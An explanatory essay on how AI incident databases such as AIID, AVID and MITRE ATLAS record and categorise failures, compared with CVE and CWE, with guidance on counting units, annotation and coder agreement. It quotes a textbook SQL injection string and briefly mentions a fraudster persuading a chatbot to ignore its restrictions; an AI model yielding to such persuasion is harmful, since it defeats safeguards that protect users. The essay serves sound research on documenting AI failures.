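# How AI incidents distribute across failure categories, and how to build a taxonomy of machine-learning weaknesses from them

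## Incidents, vulnerabilities and weaknesses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm. Examples include a driverless car running a red light and a fraud-detection algorithm leading officials to accuse innocent families. Several organisations keep public databases of such events, and researchers sort the entries into failure categories, which describe how the system failed. They hope to learn which failures recur, so that developers can prevent them.

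Computer security has a longer history of this kind of record-keeping and has two public lists. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) covers individual flaws in individual products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) covers the types of mistake that produce those flaws. Software flaws are concentrated in a small number of weakness types. Finding out whether AI incidents are too, and whether a comparable list of machine-learning weaknesses can be derived from them, first requires distinguishing several things that everyday language treats as the same.

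### One software flaw from start to finish

The *CWE Glossary*, maintained by the non-profit MITRE Corporation along with the rest of CWE, defines a weakness as a condition in software, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A well-known example is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. In a worked example in *CWE-89*, MITRE's entry for this weakness, a web application lets logged-in users search for their own items by name. It builds the query by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks. A user called wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "name" ends the item name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. It now looks for rows where the owner is wiley and the item matches, or where a equals a. Because a always equals a, the database returns every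 item in the table, whoever owns it. Developers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a specific component of a particular product. It results from a weakness, and someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. One example is CVE-2023-34362, a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software program that organisations use to exchange files.

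The incident began on 27 May 2023, when a criminal group known as CL0P started exploiting the flaw, according to the *#StopRansomware* advisory from the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The group planted a web shell, a small program that gives an intruder remote control of a web server, and stole data through it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attacks affected thousands of organisations that year.

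One weakness can appear in many vulnerabilities, and one vulnerability can lead to many incidents. The database behind GCVE's *CWE-89* page lists 28,436 vulnerability records that refer to SQL injection, though the figure includes GitHub advisories as well as CVE records. Attackers used one of those vulnerabilities in thousands of break-ins. Counts of weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents therefore give very different pictures of the same problem, and percentages based on different kinds of count are not directly comparable.

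### The same steps in an AI case

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families fell into severe financial difficulty, and many children went into foster care. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, use the case to show how hard it can be to define a single incident. The incident would start when the algorithm's faulty components entered the decision process, but it is unclear when that happened or when harm of this kind ends. There are also reasons for an editor to treat the scandal as one incident and reasons to treat each family's case as a separate one.

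Identifying the underlying defect is harder still. The MOVEit incident involved a defect in a named product, which its maker could repair. The label "discriminatory algorithm" in the Dutch case identifies no such defect. It describes what the algorithm did to people, but not whether the fault lay in the training data, the choice of variables, the threshold for suspicion or officials who took a score as proof. Finding out requires investigating the system itself, and more press coverage of the victims will not be enough. MITRE's definition of a vulnerability also requires that someone can exploit the flaw, and no attacker appears in the Dutch case. Even a complete account of the defect might therefore not identify a vulnerability in the security sense.

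Car crashes present the opposite difficulty. The time, place and vehicle model are usually clear, but the technical cause is often missing. Paeth and colleagues point to separate entries involving the same vehicle models, where one car braked unexpectedly on a highway and another misidentified a stop sign. These are clearly different failures, but individual reports often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish one crash from another, and some investigations group such crashes together.

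A security analyst with the MOVEit code can trace the theft to a line that builds a query. Someone working from AI incident records has to reason backwards from the harm, using evidence that journalists gathered for another purpose. I think this difference is the main obstacle to copying CWE for machine learning.

### Harm, behaviour, cause, attack and weakness

AI taxonomies often combine five different things in one list. Harm is damage to people, property or the environment. System behaviour is what the system did, such as braking or flagging a family. A failure cause is the technical reason for that behaviour in one incident. An attack is what an adversary does to exploit a weakness, and many AI incidents involve none. A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many products. It may have the same description as a failure cause, but it must also apply to later incidents.

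| | MOVEit Transfer | Dutch childcare benefits | Car brakes on a highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Data theft at thousands of organisations | False accusations, financial hardship, family separation | A crash or a near miss |
| Behaviour | Database runs an outsider's text as a command | Algorithm contributes to discriminatory accusations | Car brakes unexpectedly |
| Failure cause | Program puts outside input into a query unchecked | Requires an inquiry into the system | Often absent from reports |
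| Attack | SQL injection, then a web shell | None reported | None reported |
| Weakness | CWE-89 | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause |

The taxonomy of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) mixes causes, attacks, behaviours and harms. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its matrix, in which the heading "Model Bypass" covers bad features, insufficient training data and adversarial examples. The first two are causes, but adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, belong with attacks. The matrix also includes toxicity, which is a behaviour, and physical safety, which concerns harm.

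A list that mixes incidents, vulnerabilities and weaknesses may be fine for an auditor who wants a checklist of concerns, but it makes counts unreliable. Suppose a prankster puts stickers on a stop sign, a car's vision model misreads it, and the car hits a cyclist. One coder could file the crash under adversarial examples, a second under insufficient training data and a third under physical safety. All three would be right, so the totals would depend on who did the filing.

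Two taxonomies attached to the AI Incident Database avoid some of this because each has a narrower purpose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built one that classifies harm. The other, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), classifies what a system was for, which techniques it used and why it failed. Because the evidence is often limited, GMF lets annotators mark a cause as known or only likely. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 214 of the more than 750 incidents had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF ones.

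Security specialists have not fully separated attacks from weaknesses. MITRE describes "SQL injection" as an attack-oriented phrase, while the formal name of CWE-89 describes the mistake, a failure to neutralize special elements in a command. MITRE was still correcting such names in October 2026, two decades into the project, when it replaced *CWE-564*'s old name, "SQL Injection: Hibernate", with one that describes what the developer did wrong. The distinction is harder to make for AI, and MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* acknowledges that common attacks remain hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses.

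### What CVE and CWE are for

CVE gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one identifier, so that vendors, customers and researchers know they mean the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, which include software makers, assign the identifiers. For example, Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-96303 to a flaw in its PowerShell software in October 2026, according to GCVE. The same record lists the weakness as CWE-358, an improperly implemented security check.

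That second step, from the individual flaw to its type, is called root-cause mapping. The types come from CWE, a list that CISA sponsors and MITRE runs through a federally sponsored institute. The edition of 28 October 2026 contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). An entry typically describes the mistake, its consequences and ways to prevent it, so CWE can help developers avoid the mistake when they write code.

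Schwengber Kelm, Bockermann and Frochte (2026), in *Multi-Class vs. Multi-Label BERT for CVE-to-CWE Mapping*, examined 249,867 CVE records from 1999 to 2024 and found that 77% had no CWE entry. People still do most CVE-to-CWE mapping by hand, while the yearly volume has grown from about 1,500 records to more than 40,000. Numbering authorities also tend to pick entries that are too broad, a problem MITRE has raised repeatedly. Software weaknesses are better documented than those in machine learning, but the statistics on them also rest on partial and uneven labels.

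"Too broad" has a fairly exact meaning here, because CWE arranges weaknesses at four levels of abstraction. MITRE distinguishes the levels partly by how many of five dimensions a description specifies: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. SQL injection has related entries at every level.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract; names a mistake without saying where it occurs | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization |
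| Class | Usually independent of language and technology; one or two dimensions | CWE-74, Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component |
| Base | Detailed enough to suggest methods of detection and prevention; two or three dimensions | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| Variant | Tied to a type of product, language or technology; three to five dimensions | CWE-564, the same mistake in programs that use the database library Hibernate |

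The levels matter because a pillar is too broad to be of much use to a developer. MITRE discourages mapping vulnerabilities to the pillar *CWE-707* and recommends its descendants instead, yet Schwengber Kelm and colleagues found it on 194 records. The pillar also covers improper validation of a generative model's output. Counting at that level therefore groups a database flaw with a chatbot flaw, although their repairs have little in common. Counting at variant level splits a single familiar mistake across many small entries. Any statement about how concentrated failures are needs to specify the level used for counting.

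CWE also has entries that group related weaknesses but are not weaknesses themselves. MITRE called these entries "categories" until October 2026, when it renamed them "groupings" because users kept confusing categories with classes. In AI research, a failure category can be a weakness, a harm or a loose collection of both.

### The main AI collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, records incidents, including near-harm. Its editors file dangers that have not yet led to a known event separately, as "issues". Each incident is based on one or more reports, which are individual articles or documents about it. Krawczyk and colleagues note that by March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents would therefore mostly measure press attention.

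Two other collections draw incidents from public reports, although their methods and tools differ: the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

AVID holds vulnerabilities and what it calls reports, which are concrete cases rather than press articles. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site. AVID defines vulnerabilities more broadly than MITRE does, including biases that do harm without any attacker. For example, one report concerns a language model that rates the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country.

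MITRE ATLAS lists techniques for attacking AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data or crafting inputs that evade detection. It is the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. It is useful for defending a model but of little use for understanding the Dutch benefits case, which did not involve an attack.

### Why the distribution matters

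Counting failures by type helps direct prevention. Progress Software's repair of MOVEit protected MOVEit's customers, while a programming framework that makes parameterized queries the default protects products that nobody has written yet. If a few weaknesses cause most failures, working on those few will prevent more than spreading the same effort evenly over hundreds, at least where the damage per failure is similar. Because damage can vary, MITRE's annual ranking of dangerous software weaknesses considers both frequency and average severity.

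But identifying the common weakness does not remove it. In March 2024, CISA (2024) and the FBI responded to the MOVEit thefts by urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection, a flaw the industry had known how to prevent for two decades. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* notes that others had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

A large category may be a poor place for AI developers to start, because it helps only if it corresponds to something they can change. "Improper neutralization in an SQL command" points to a particular repair, but "discrimination" and "collision" do not, however many incidents they contain, because quite different flaws can lead to either.

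## Choosing the records and the unit to count

Researchers who count AI incidents by failure category rely on earlier decisions about what counts as one incident. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), editors decide which events to include and which articles describe the same event. These decisions affect the size of every category.

### How an event becomes a record

Sean McGregor, who founded the database, writes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that anyone can submit a source and that people review it. The source is often a news article, but it can also be a court filing, a recall notice or a company's own disclosure. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editor then enters the source as a report and searches for an existing incident about the same event. If there is none, and the event qualifies, the editor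 creates an incident ID with its own title, date and description of about 500 characters.

To qualify, a submission must describe a specific event in which an identifiable AI system played a causal role in harm or near harm, and at least one source must support the essentials. Editors judge the causal role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, a case in which a company's AI programme exposed employee data through a failure of ordinary access controls would not qualify, because no AI component caused the exposure.

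An event counts as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The database therefore tends to leave out failures that good engineering catches.

AIID puts some of the material it excludes into a separate collection of issues. A paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack belongs in that collection. A chatbot's invented legal citation is normally a product error or an issue while it is in a private draft, and becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court.

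Editors add later reports about the same event to the existing incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates, the regulator's notice does not count as a second incident. Editors may record a separate event as a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. When nobody knows which system was involved, they usually link the two events as related. They can also give a repeated event its own full entry if merging would hide differences in the people or places involved.

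Atherton and McGregor let editors keep one incident for a whole influence operation and another for a single episode within it, if both are useful to people searching the database. This suits an archive, but a researcher who adds up the entries will count the episode twice.

### Hard cases

Paeth and colleagues, who include AIID's editors, describe several cases that these rules do not settle. AIID lists a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, as its own incident. It also lists Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine as one incident, although this consists of many separate acts over a long period. Journalists often combine such acts into a larger story and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

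A language model with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if its answers rarely contain made-up information. Most of those failures are nearly identical, and few will ever have their own article.

Harm to society can be even harder to record. One AIID incident concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that AIID included such cases. Under the October 2026 guide, editors should treat a statistical disparity as an issue if the source identifies no particular events, so an editor who received the YouTube case today might file it differently. Because the guide does not require a general revision of older entries, a comparison across years may mix entries filed under different rules.

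Paeth and colleagues point out that even developers and operators may lack the technical details missing from press reports. Logs can be incomplete or corrupted, and customers can modify a model after they receive it. AIID's editors leave out technical claims that their sources do not establish, and they can call a system "implicated" without proof that it was defective. Anyone who later assigns a failure cause is therefore usually adding an inference to the record.

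### What one incident contains

AIID held 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, and 6,173 in May, according to McGregor. Its incident IDs had reached 1,618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The highest ID may slightly exceed the number of live incidents, because editors retire an ID when they merge duplicates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the front page of a tracker that classifies AIID's records, gives a total of 1,600.

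A different collection method produces a very different total. The OECD's incident monitor (2025) lists about 17,048 entries drawn from a news database, more than ten times as many as AIID. The two totals count different things, because the OECD's includes hazards, which AIID would file as issues.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking even within one database. Suppose a robotaxi collision attracts 40 reports, while eight court filings with invented citations attract two each. The collision ranks first by number of reports, 40 to 16, but the filings rank first by number of incidents, eight to one. If all eight lawyers used the same drafting tool, and it failed in the same way each time, counting distinct failures would reduce the eight filings to one.

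| Unit | Robotaxi collision | Invented citations | Share for invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 40 | 16 | 29% |
| Incident | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| System and mechanism | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Counting reports gives the most weight to the events that interested the press. Counting incidents is better for measuring how often people suffered a certain kind of recorded harm. Counting each combination of system and mechanism once is better for finding distinct flaws, since an eighth court filing with the same failure from the same tool adds little to what the first seven showed about that tool. This count is often impossible, because many lawyers do not disclose which tool they used.

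Incidents also vary widely in size. Among the entries AIID added in summer 2026, one covers Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Two others cover delivery robots from different companies that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. Counting incidents gives the two crashes together twice the weight of all the Discord bans.

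The incident is the best starting unit for a weakness taxonomy, provided that each entry also names the system and mechanism where the sources give them. The researcher can then count repeated failures separately or together. Reports are useful as evidence about an incident, but an incident should not count for more because it has more reports.

### Which failures reach the database

Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to under-represent harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like ordinary administration. This favours mistakes by vehicles and robots, along with chatbot conversations that end in violence or suicide. When floodwater carried a Waymo robotaxi off a San Antonio road, the failure was obvious. A hiring model that slowly gets worse as the pool of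 applicants changes may perform poorly without giving anyone a reason to contact a reporter. Categories such as data drift and poor training data will therefore look smaller in AIID than they are.

Some errors are also unusually easy to check. A judge can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, and the court may then publish an order about it. A made-up citation in an internal company memo may mislead a manager without becoming public. So a large number of court cases shows that language models fabricate sources, but not that they do so more often in law than elsewhere.

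Deliberate misuse also inflates the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tagged about half of AIID's incidents as intentionally caused, and deepfake video generation was the most common purpose of the systems involved. It used a language model to assign the labels, so these figures are approximate. In many deepfake cases the video generator did what its user asked, so there is no technical failure to classify. Removing the intentional incidents would roughly double the share of any category that contained only accidents, for example from 10% to 20%.

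Some misuse should stay in the records, however. McGregor argues that if a hosted model was supposed to refuse a request and did not, the case is also a security incident. A fraudster who persuades a chatbot to ignore its restrictions has exposed a flaw in them, while one who uses a voice-cloning tool as its maker intended may not have exposed any flaw.

An editor's own research can also change the totals. AI-generated election videos in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through cases that foreign media had missed. Atherton placed 25 of the 148 entries from summer 2026 in a group on political influence operations, and 14 of those 25 concern Kosovo. Without them, the group's share of the batch would fall from 17% to 8%. The search improved AIID's coverage of a small country, but Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.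 Coverage of other countries presumably still has large gaps, since few get the same attention.

The delay between an event and its entry in AIID distorts trends. One incident in the same summer batch, a wrongful arrest in Maryland involving facial recognition, dates from June 2021. The batch was 37% larger than the 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's (2026) earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, but part of that increase came from old cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also notes that AIID's figures for past years continue to change. Counts for recent years will therefore tend to be too low, particularly for failures that become public through slow court cases.

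Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's tracker occurred before deployment. This mostly follows from AIID's rules, which exclude benchmark failures and errors that stay inside testing. A few tests do have outside effects, and Atherton's group of agent incidents includes some from evaluations. But a flaw that developers routinely find and repair before release will hardly appear, even if it is among the most common mistakes in machine learning. AIID is therefore a poor source for categories such as badly designed training objectives or contaminated test data, and developers' bug reports would be a better one.

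### Why neither collection gives a failure rate

A CVE record does not require any harm. A researcher can find a flaw in a product, report it to the vendor and obtain a record before any attacker uses it. AIID would generally treat the same discovery in an AI system as an issue. It would become an incident if attackers used the flaw, or if a real target came close to harm and something outside the system prevented that harm.

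The two lists therefore miss different things. CVE depends on someone looking for flaws and disclosing them, so software that nobody examines can appear to have none. AIID depends on someone noticing harm and publicising it, so it can miss a system whose victims do not know that an algorithm judged them. If software weaknesses turn out to be more concentrated than AI failures, some of the difference may come from how people find and report them.

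Neither list includes the number of systems in use, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Aviation measures use in passenger miles, and the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* reports an 81-fold fall in air travel deaths since 1970 after adjusting for them. McGregor similarly describes autonomous cars as becoming safer per mile while companies deploy more of them. If a fleet has 20 crashes over 10 million miles in one year and 40 over 40 million miles in the next, the number of crashes doubles, but the rate falls from two per million miles to one.

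Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. People also used far more AI in those years, so the rise alone doesn't show that AI became more prone to incidents. The OECD divides its own incident count by the volume of AI news and finds that this share has fallen. That adjusts for press interest in AI, but not for how much AI is used, which could be measured in miles driven or decisions made.

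For any failure category, the number of records is roughly

*records = uses × failures per use × chance that a failure becomes a record.*

Someone choosing what to prevent first doesn't need to separate the first two terms, because their product is the number of failures that occurred. The main obstacle is the last term, the share of failures that get recorded. Suppose there were 1,000 robotaxi collisions, of which one in ten enters the database, and 100,000 wrongful refusals of benefits, of which one in a thousand does. Each category would have 100 records, although the refusals are 100 times as common. Collecting more records in the same way would not correct this error.

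The same formula applies to CVE if we replace "failures per use" with flaws per product, and the last term with the chance that someone finds and discloses a flaw. A CVE record counts the same whether ten organisations or ten million people use the product.

### Records from companies and governments

Companies could supply much of what is missing, because they see complaints and internal errors that never reach the press. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that they rarely share this information because an honest account of how a product hurt someone is useful to lawyers suing the company as well as to engineers. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

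McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would do less for a public taxonomy because the explanations of what caused the incidents would stay inside the company. Bug reports and user complaints may be easier to share, since companies already collect them without describing them as harm.

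He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and to label them clearly as such. Governments already coordinate information about software vulnerabilities, and companies resist this less than they resist the collection of evidence about harmful products. This would probably produce a better record of attacks on AI systems but little about cases such as the Dutch benefits scandal. The label matters because a researcher who added a government's security records to AIID without separating them would make attacks look more common only because governments had started with them.

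McGregor names two laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, that already require certain reports to authorities, but only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), which may delay some European reporting. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms, including hazards and failure modes, and create a path to federal reporting.

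Compulsory reports should contain more technical detail than news articles, and they could reveal failures that no journalist had heard of. They would also over-represent severe events at regulated companies. Their effect on public counts is probably small for now. McGregor notes that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale does not yet exist, and a report that an authority does not release adds nothing to AIID. When these records appear, researchers should keep them separate, or they could mistake an increase in reporting caused by a new legal duty for an increase in failures.

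### Settling the rules before counting

A researcher should write down the following choices before reading the incidents closely. Otherwise, the researcher can easily adjust them, perhaps without noticing, until the result looks sensible.

1. **Scope.** State the question in one sentence. For a taxonomy of machine-learning weaknesses, it might be "Which technical failures contributed to harm after release?" Keep issues and pre-deployment cases in separate tables.
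2. **Snapshot.** Download one copy of the database and record its date. Use that copy throughout, since editors merge and revise entries.
3. **Dates.** Use the date of the event, not the date on which AIID added it. Set a cut-off at least a year before the snapshot if the aim is to compare years, and treat even the older totals as provisional.
4. **Unit.** Count incidents. Where a campaign and one of its episodes both have entries, keep only one. Give events with the same system and mechanism a shared label, so that a second count can treat them as one.
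5. **Exclusions.** Set aside misuse in which the system worked as intended, but keep cases in which someone defeated a safeguard. Write an example for each rule and record how many incidents it removes.
6. **Recount.** Repeat the calculation with repeated failures merged, and again without any cluster that came from an editor's special search. If the order of the categories changes, publish each version.

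## Assigning failure categories to incident records

Once a researcher has chosen the set of incidents, someone has to read the record of each one and decide why the system failed. GMF, the taxonomy of goals, methods and failures, sets out a procedure for doing this from press reports.

### Incident 72, step by step

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer at a building site, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017), no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police released him a few hours later. The AI Incident Database lists the event as incident 72, with 26 reports.

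Pittaras and McGregor (2023) use this case to demonstrate GMF in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The annotator works through six steps.

1. Identify the system's goal. The reports describe software that translates posts, so the goal is "Translation".
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal. Incident 59 concerns Google Translate, which paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In incident 216, a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
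3. Gather what specialists know about such systems, including their trouble with languages that have little training text.
4. Choose the likely methods. One report mentions Facebook's recent move to neural machine translation, which supports "Neural Network". Specialist knowledge adds "Distributional Learning", in which a model learns what words mean from the words around them.
5. Search the earlier incidents again, this time for ones that share the method.
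6. Choose the likely failure causes. Here they are "Distributional Bias", roughly a skewed mix of training examples, and "Limited Training Data". A supporting passage explains that Arabic's many dialects make it hard for machines to translate.

The annotator links each label to a passage in the reports, explains the choice in a comment and marks the label "known" or "potential". On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means it probably does.

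By that standard, "Translation" is known. The two failure causes seem more like potential ones, because the passage about dialects explains why Arabic is difficult in general, not what went wrong in Facebook's model. Another explanation is possible, since Arabic speakers told the newspaper Haaretz that the transliteration Facebook used was not a real Arabic word but resembled the verb "to hurt". If the unfamiliar string caused the error, more training text in Arabic dialects might not have helped.

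GMF's failure causes cover only technical faults. The arrest also depended on police officers acting on a machine translation without asking anyone who could read the original. Facebook's practice of automatically showing high-confidence translations may also have contributed. A weakness taxonomy should include design choices like this one, since developers can change them.

Looking up similar incidents gives the annotator useful context, but it also lets mistakes spread. If someone wrongly labels incident 59 "Distributional Bias", the next translation error is more likely to receive the same label, and the category grows partly through copying. Pittaras and McGregor also plan to show new annotators the labels that others have chosen. Annotators who have seen the same labels will probably agree more often, so a researcher who wants to measure agreement should have them label the incidents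 independently first.

### The first 41 incidents

In GMF's first round, machine-learning researchers and engineers at PhD level annotated 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes to each incident, and marked 51% of these labels as "potential".

The share of labels marked as only potential was probably higher for failure causes than for labels overall. The averages imply about 304 labels, of which 156 were potential and 49 described system goals. Pittaras and McGregor note that a system's goal is nearly always known. If all 49 goal labels were known, the 156 potential labels made up 61% of the remaining 255, which described methods and causes.

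Annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident when they had to create new labels, but only three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed. At the faster rate, one person could label 1,600 incidents in 80 to 133 hours, so human coding of the whole database looks feasible. However, five minutes is too short to read 26 reports closely.

### One label or several

Pittaras and McGregor allow several causes per incident because one flaw can compound another. For example, a system may have a distributional bias that engineers cannot diagnose because the model is opaque. MIT's AI Incident Tracker requires a single category in each of its taxonomies. This makes the categories' shares of incidents add up to 100%, but for incident 72 the coder would have to drop one of two plausible causes more or less arbitrarily.

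Percentages are ambiguous when an incident can have more than one label. The 41 incidents in GMF's first round had about 155 failure-cause labels. A cause found in 20 incidents would appear in 49% of incidents but make up only 13% of labels. Counting labels also gives an incident with six causes six times the weight of an incident with one. To avoid this, the researcher can count each of the six causes as one sixth.

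A weakness taxonomy works better with several labels per incident than with one, because each contributing cause is a possible place to prevent the failure. Annotators should still add a label only if removing that cause would probably have prevented the failure or made it less harmful. Without this test, the number of labels will depend on how many causes each annotator can imagine. Annotators can also mark a main cause where the evidence singles one out, which allows a second count with one label per incident.

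*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) filters labels automatically instead. A language model classified each AIID incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes labels that the model assigns inconsistently, but not a mistake it makes every time.

### When the cause is unknown

If the reports don't give a cause, a coder who has to choose one will probably pick a familiar cause. These guesses make large categories larger and can make failures look more concentrated than they are.

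Some classification schemes let coders record uncertainty instead of guessing. The AI Incident Database tells annotators who use CSET's harm taxonomy to enter "maybe" when they are unsure, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes "indeterminate" alongside true and false. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page describes a less useful option, "Other", for recording whether a human or an AI was the main cause. It covers both cases where the cause was neither and cases where the answer is ambiguous, so nobody can separate the two afterwards.

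Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to use generic "Unknown" tags for the people and companies in an incident, because the tags carry no information and distort totals. They prefer a broader description that the evidence supports, such as "chatbot developers", or no tag. The same approach works for causes. If the sources show that the training data was at fault but not how, the coder can choose a general data category, much as an analyst might map a poorly documented vulnerability to a CWE class. If the sources don't show any cause, the coder should leave the cause blank and explain why in a separate status field.

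| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The evidence makes the cause almost certain | A recall notice identifies a software error |
| Potential | The evidence makes one cause probable | Limited training data in incident 72 |
| Unknown | The evidence does not favour any cause | A car brakes and no investigation follows |
| No technical failure | The system did what its user wanted | A fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool |
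| Not on the list | The cause is clear but no category fits | A new kind of flaw, set aside for review |

"No technical failure" is a finding and should not be counted as missing information. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) applies the same principle when it tests a list of security risks for language-model applications. It treats "out of scope" as the correct answer for a hiring tool whose bias is a real harm but not a vulnerability in a language model.

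The published results should include the number of incidents whose cause is unknown. Suppose that 30 of 100 incidents are traced to poor training data, 30 are traced to other causes and 40 have no known cause. Poor training data accounts for 50% of the incidents with known causes, but its share of all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The 50% figure is a fair estimate for all the incidents only if the unexplained ones resemble the explained ones. They may not, since some flaws are easier to see from outside than others.

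### How to measure agreement

If two coders independently give the same incident different causes, at least one of them may be wrong, or the categories may overlap. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of incidents to which they give the same label. But coders will sometimes agree by chance, especially if they both use one category most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

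*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding the results gives the chance agreement. If both coders put half the incidents in category A and half in category B, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If both put 90% in A and 10% in B, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

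The table shows what this does to two sets of 200 incidents. The coders disagree equally often in both.

| | Even categories | Concentrated categories |
|---|---|---|
| Each coder's totals for A and B | 100 and 100 | 180 and 20 |
| Both choose A | 85 | 165 |
| Both choose B | 85 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

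Concentration makes a high kappa harder to reach because coders agree more often by chance. In the concentrated set, the coders would need to agree on almost 95% of incidents to reach 0.70. The low score points to a real problem. Each coder put 20 incidents in the rare category, but only five of them were the same. Anyone studying that category would get a largely different set of cases from each coder, despite the 85% agreement overall.

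Researchers should publish the observed agreement and the full table of coders' choices alongside kappa. If incidents can have several causes, coders answer a separate yes-or-no question for each cause, and each question gets its own kappa. For rare causes, kappa can be low even when coders agree on most incidents, because chance agreement is high. If each coder applies a label to 5% of incidents, chance agreement is about 90%.

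Pittaras and McGregor treat low agreement between coders as a sign that an incident is opaque and hard to diagnose. That is plausible when the reports contain little technical detail. When coders disagree about an incident that had a thorough public investigation, the category definitions are a more likely cause.

### Human coders and language models

A fixed list gives human coders the same definitions and makes coding faster, but they can still disagree. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, two researchers coded 16 incidents, and three then applied a revised version to five. The three disagreed most about harm, which two of them knew much less about, and concluded that coders needed guidelines. Language models agreed less well with the human coders, with a score of about 0.55, so the paper recommends using them only to support human annotation.

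MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pipeline that called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model read the reports, summarised the incident, identified the harms and assigned the risk categories. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The pipeline also stored a short justification for every decision and rated whether the reports contained enough information.

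These justifications help people find mistakes, but a model can write a convincing reason for a wrong label. Requiring an exact quotation from a report, as GMF does, would be safer because a program can check that the report contains it.

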